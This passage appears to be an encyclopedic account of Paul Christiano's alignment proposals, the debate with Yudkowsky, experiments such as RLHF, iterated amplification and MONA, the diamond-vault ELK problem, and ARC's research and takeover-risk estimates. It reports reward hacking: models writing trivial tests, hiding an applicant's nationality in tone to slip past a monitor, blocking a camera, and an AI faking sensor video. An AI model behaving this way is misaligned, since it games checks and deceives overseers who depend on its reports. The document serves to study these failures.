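A commenter on Taylor's post asked how anyone could become confident enough in such a system's reasoning without knowing what good reasoning is. Christiano answered that people happily use a toaster without a theory of toaster design, if they watched a less capable engineer build it and saw no tricks. The commenter objected that people have long experience of toasters, and that a rival superintelligence could not exploit a mistake in one.

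### Yudkowsky's objections

MIRI (2018) published Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of ALBA and IDA in May of that year, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky's main objection was to the bootstrapping lemma. He argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned, and compared such a system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. In the same way, thousands of kind people could follow instructions that together run a program none of them understands, and their kindness would have no effect on what the program does.

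Christiano had described a large amplified system to Yudkowsky in similar terms, as people who each work for a day and pass messages, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He asked how workers who could learn algebra in a day, but had no time for calculus, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a mathematically demanding way to train neural networks. He thought they could only do so by blindly operating a more intelligent system, and that nothing would ensure this system shared their values.

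Christiano said he had never argued that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that were not optimising for anything harmful, and to combine them without introducing new harmful optimisation. He conceded that if the workers ended up running an unaligned optimiser, they would be "back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into small pieces, and he proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

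Yudkowsky also saw a flaw in the comparison with AlphaGo Zero. The rules of Go decide who has won, so there is always an outside check on whether the program is improving. IDA has no such check and can only amplify the judgement its human already has. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought that would be good enough for the questions people face.

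Yudkowsky was excited by the approach's use of imitation. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending mobile phone signals through the computer's memory. An AI that exactly imitated a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would only do what that person would do. But an exact imitation of a human needs all of that human's abilities as well as the machine's own, so Yudkowsky thought that only a superintelligence could manage it. Developers would then need an aligned superintelligence before they could begin. He thought the safety of an imperfect imitation would depend on the kind of imperfection. He would largely trust an AI known to be exactly like a slightly less intelligent Christiano, but not one that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human, because it might do harm in ways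 they couldn't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not realistic, but said he was relying instead on informed oversight and on training that prevents catastrophic behaviour in the worst case. He said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either was impossible. He considered both problems hard and had not solved them.

Yudkowsky later questioned the value of recursion itself. He argued that if people can inspect each small step of reasoning and tell that the steps will add up to something intelligent and safe, they already know enough to build an aligned AI directly. Christiano accepted that any safe method of amplification could probably also be used to build a safe AI that doesn't use amplification but needs a great deal of computing power. He called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. But he compared amplification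 to AlphaGo Zero, which used an algorithm that would play perfect Go with unlimited computing power but still needed the repeated cycle of search and training to play well in practice.

Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate difficulties, but thought MIRI's theoretical research faced most of them too. Yudkowsky didn't think the scheme worked as it stood, but he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

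Wei Dai raised a related problem, and Christiano awarded him $5,000 for it in the prize contest. Small questions are safer for a human overseer because a short message has less room for manipulation. But a person who sees only a fragment of a task may be unable to tell whether an answer would help the user or undermine the user's control. Dai therefore doubted that an AI could safely learn to be corrigible, meaning open to human correction, from such fragments.

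## Experiments on these methods and Christiano's later research

Christiano had proposed settling part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky by experiment, and over the following years he and others tested several parts of his approach. None of the experiments tried the whole scheme on a system more capable than its overseers.

### Learning from human judgements

An approval-directed agent needs a cheap way to learn what its overseer would approve of. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found one for tasks that people can judge by watching. People saw pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in which the agent was doing better. A neural network then learned to assign rewards that would explain their choices. If its rewards add up to *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second, the predicted probability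 that a person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

An ordinary RL algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards, while people went on comparing new clips.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, results on seven Atari games were mixed. The agent beat the ordinary RL baseline at the racing game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. The feedback had to continue throughout training. When it all came at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

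This was an early version of RLHF. It tested whether a machine can learn a person's judgement from a modest amount of feedback, but not what happens when the person can't judge the work. The agent also wasn't approval-directed, because it maximised its total reward over time and could take a poorly rated action to get more reward later. The paper does not cite the blog.

### Amplification on five puzzles

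A year later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei ran the first test of IDA, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They trained a neural network on five kinds of puzzle without giving it the correct answers. Instead of a human overseer, they used a hand-written program that could split a question into easier ones and combine their answers.

One puzzle involves a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, H asks X where the item is after six, asks where an item in that place would be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. X can learn the six-shuffle answers from pairs of three-shuffle questions, and H can answer the three-shuffle questions without X by looking up three single shuffles.

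At first X answers at random, so it can learn only from the questions that H gets right without help. As X improves, H can use its answers to solve harder questions, which X then learns from. To avoid calling H every time, the researchers trained a second network to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. They counted the calls to H because each one would take up a person's time in a real application.

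| Puzzle | Question | How H split it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 identical shuffles? | Two runs of half the length, plus one step if the number is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
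| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask the same question there | 20,000 |

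For comparison, the researchers trained a network on the correct answers in the usual way, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned to solve all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce its own training answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the aim as matching ordinary training with less information, and by that standard the experiment succeeded.

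Errors built up a little. H needed several correct answers from X to solve a harder question, so its answers were slightly less accurate than X's answers one level down. X was also always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. X still learned the puzzles, which is some evidence that errors need not grow out of control, although these puzzles have exact answers and H always split them correctly.

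The basic cycle of amplification and distillation worked in the experiment. The experiment could not settle Yudkowsky's doubt about whether people can divide up real intellectual work, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that divide neatly and no human took part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this in a list of simplifications. The experiment also did not test alignment, since X had nothing to gain by deceiving H. This paper does not cite the blog either.

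### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into short sections. GPT-3 summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. For training, people wrote and compared summaries at each level. They could check a summary against the section or shorter summaries it was based on, without reading the whole book. The researchers estimated that collecting each piece of feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much.

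The test used 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's out of seven. The best model got a six for just over 5% of its summaries and a five for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand" for a dance, but the model was given only that passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal.

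Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification and credited the 2018 paper as a direct inspiration. The method was only part of IDA, since a fixed program divided the books and the team did not distil the result into a model that could summarise a whole book in one go. Training on the higher levels also brought no improvement. The study showed that decomposition can greatly reduce the work of giving human feedback on a realistic task. It also gave some support to the critics, since the mistake about the dance came from judging a fragment without its context, which is close to what Dai had warned about.

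### A recent test of approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a method much closer to approval-direction. They cite Christiano's 2014 essay as having a similar aim, which they made precise enough to test. They were worried about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Reward hacking is especially hard to catch when it takes several steps, because an early step may look harmless and set up a later one.

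Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected future rewards.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still follow a long plan, but training only encourages steps whose value the overseer can foresee. A trick that raises reward three steps later gets no extra reward now.

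The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three settings, with the same feedback for both:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as judged by a separate set of tests.
- **Loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality noticed nothing. The MONA model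 did about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
- **A camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored with both. The MONA agent did not.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a second, fixed model made the decision after reading the rewritten application, and approval depended on how well that decision turned out. The first model soon learned to signal nationality through its tone again. This supports Christiano's original distinction between judging an action and judging its outcome.

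MONA does not help when a single action is enough to fool the overseer, such as writing a program that passes its tests by listing the expected answers. Christiano worried about a similar problem in 2014, that the description of an action might by itself mislead Hugh. The overseers in these experiments were also much simpler than Hugh, and the language models took only two steps per task. An agent limited to plans its overseer understands will also miss good ones that the overseer doesn't, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think the risks are too small to justify the loss of performance.

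Other researchers have studied what happens when the overseer remains weaker than the model it supervises. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. In 2026, Anthropic gave research on this kind of supervision to teams of AI agents, which outperformed human researchers. This is encouraging for Christiano's hope that AI can help align its successors, but the problem was well specified and the agents could measure their progress. In another study that August, Anthropic had agents work on failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception. It contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, including the problem Christiano was by then working on.

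### What a model knows but does not say

Christiano's change of direction began with a theoretical worry, not a failed experiment. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagined a model that predicts what a woman, Alice, will say next. People can check its predictions by listening to her. To predict well, the model may have learned in detail what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check claims about her thoughts. He called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check will also report it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise.

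Developers could try training the model to say what Alice is thinking by rewarding answers that sound plausible and consistent. But the model might learn to give whatever answer will please its trainer. It would tell the truth when people can check and something convincing when they can't, so it would score at least as well as an honest model. This behavior might also be easier to learn, because the model would only have to predict its trainer's reaction, using knowledge it already has, rather than translate its picture of Alice into words.

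This is a problem for IDA because an amplified overseer reasons in steps that people can follow, while a model trained on huge amounts of data may acquire something more like intuition. An experienced programmer can sense that some code will be hard to maintain without being able to explain why, and a model could make many such judgments about things nobody understands. Even many copies of a person working together may never arrive at the same knowledge, so they can't use it to evaluate the model. Christiano therefore thought it unlikely that amplification could be a complete solution on its own. He thought the same about debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

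In 2020, Christiano still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy for developers to scale up, and he told a commenter that he had not become more pessimistic. He wanted to find the hardest cases for it because he expected other methods to fail on them too. These cases would matter in practice because an AI that used inaccessible information could outcompete people who ignored it. Christiano compared those people to a company that makes every decision by running quick tests on things it can easily measure. The company's code would become unmaintainable and its customers' goodwill would run out, because the tests don't measure either one.

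### The diamond in the vault

At ARC, Christiano turned this worry into a specific puzzle. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the AI to tell people about the tampering.

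The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. There are at least two reporters it might produce. A direct translator puts what the AI knows into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" as follows:

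| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has visibly taken it | No | No |
| A thief has taken it and faked the video | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations can appear in the training data, because people would mislabel the third. Both reporters get perfect scores, so nobody can tell which one training has produced. If the labellers make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes.

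More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable AI might find a way to fool them all. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so its researchers took turns proposing a method and inventing a situation that would defeat it. ARC also invited proposals from outsiders. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, one honourable mention used pairs of situations that look identical on camera but differ in whether the diamond is really there. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers change, though a reporter could change its answer without being honest.

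*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The AI might keep track of what is at every point in space, for example, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

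### ARC's two bets

ARC now hopes to solve such problems by explaining why neural networks behave as they do. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of it. After a theft, the AI may predict the same picture for a different reason. If developers could tell the reasons apart, they could detect the tampering without seeing it.

Christiano set out the plan in August 2026. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of a model's behaviour in training, use them to predict how the model will behave in new situations, and then use those predictions to improve its training. An explanation might show, for instance, that a model only tells the truth when it believes it is being trained.

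The plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, people may be surprised, but they can eventually work out why. Christiano thinks neural networks are more complex than the systems people have explained so far but not different in kind, and he considers this bet very likely to succeed.

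The second bet is that finding an explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians discover patterns by hand and have generally managed to explain them by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated patterns in neural networks, and Christiano hopes it can also find the explanations. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests its progress by trying to predict a network's average behaviour from its internal workings, then comparing the prediction with the result of sampling, which means running the network many times and counting outcomes. Sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million test runs have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. ARC has developed methods that compete with sampling on some mathematical problems, and has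 launched a public contest to improve its methods for small networks with random settings. These problems and networks are much simpler than trained language models, so most of the second bet remains untested.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and use those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He estimates that ARC's next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptional return for one small organisation. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

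### Will existing methods be enough?

Christiano calls ARC's work a backup plan. In August 2026 he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Most of these methods are meant to influence how models generalise from their training, prevent them from doing harm, or detect misalignment. He was particularly worried that penalising bad behaviour would teach models to avoid getting caught, much as the loan model in the MONA study learned to get past its monitor. A powerful enough model might then escape human control to cheat without being penalised.

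A commenter thought Christiano's estimate of a 70–80% chance that current methods would keep working made no sense, because he had written in the same post that current models are not aligned with human intent. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. A model can cheat on its tasks and still be useful and under control. He also thought developers could push existing methods much further than they had.

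By this definition, the remaining 70–80% includes many bad outcomes. Christiano thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI would take over anyway because developers applied them badly. He saw this as one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

The commenter still disagreed about the methods. The commenter argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary RL with some adjustments to the rewards, and that no method in use has a chance of scaling to superintelligence. The commenter also said that companies supervised their most advanced models so poorly that they had taken weeks to notice the models hacking other firms. Christiano said he counted adjustments to RL as an existing method and was more optimistic that they would help, but neither persuaded the other.

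He sounded more alarmed in November. According to the summary of his interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This does not necessarily contradict his August estimate, which covered all existing methods together and concerned broadly superhuman AI. If three methods each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Real methods are unlikely to be independent, since they could all fail on the same poorly understood model.

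Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if they went at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, he fears, they will be unable to slow down even if they see that they are losing control.

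The remaining hope in the interview was that AI systems would work out how to align their successors as progress accelerated. In August, Christiano had given reasons not to rely on this. AI might speed up everything else while still producing research that only looked good in the short term, and people might not have time to check it.
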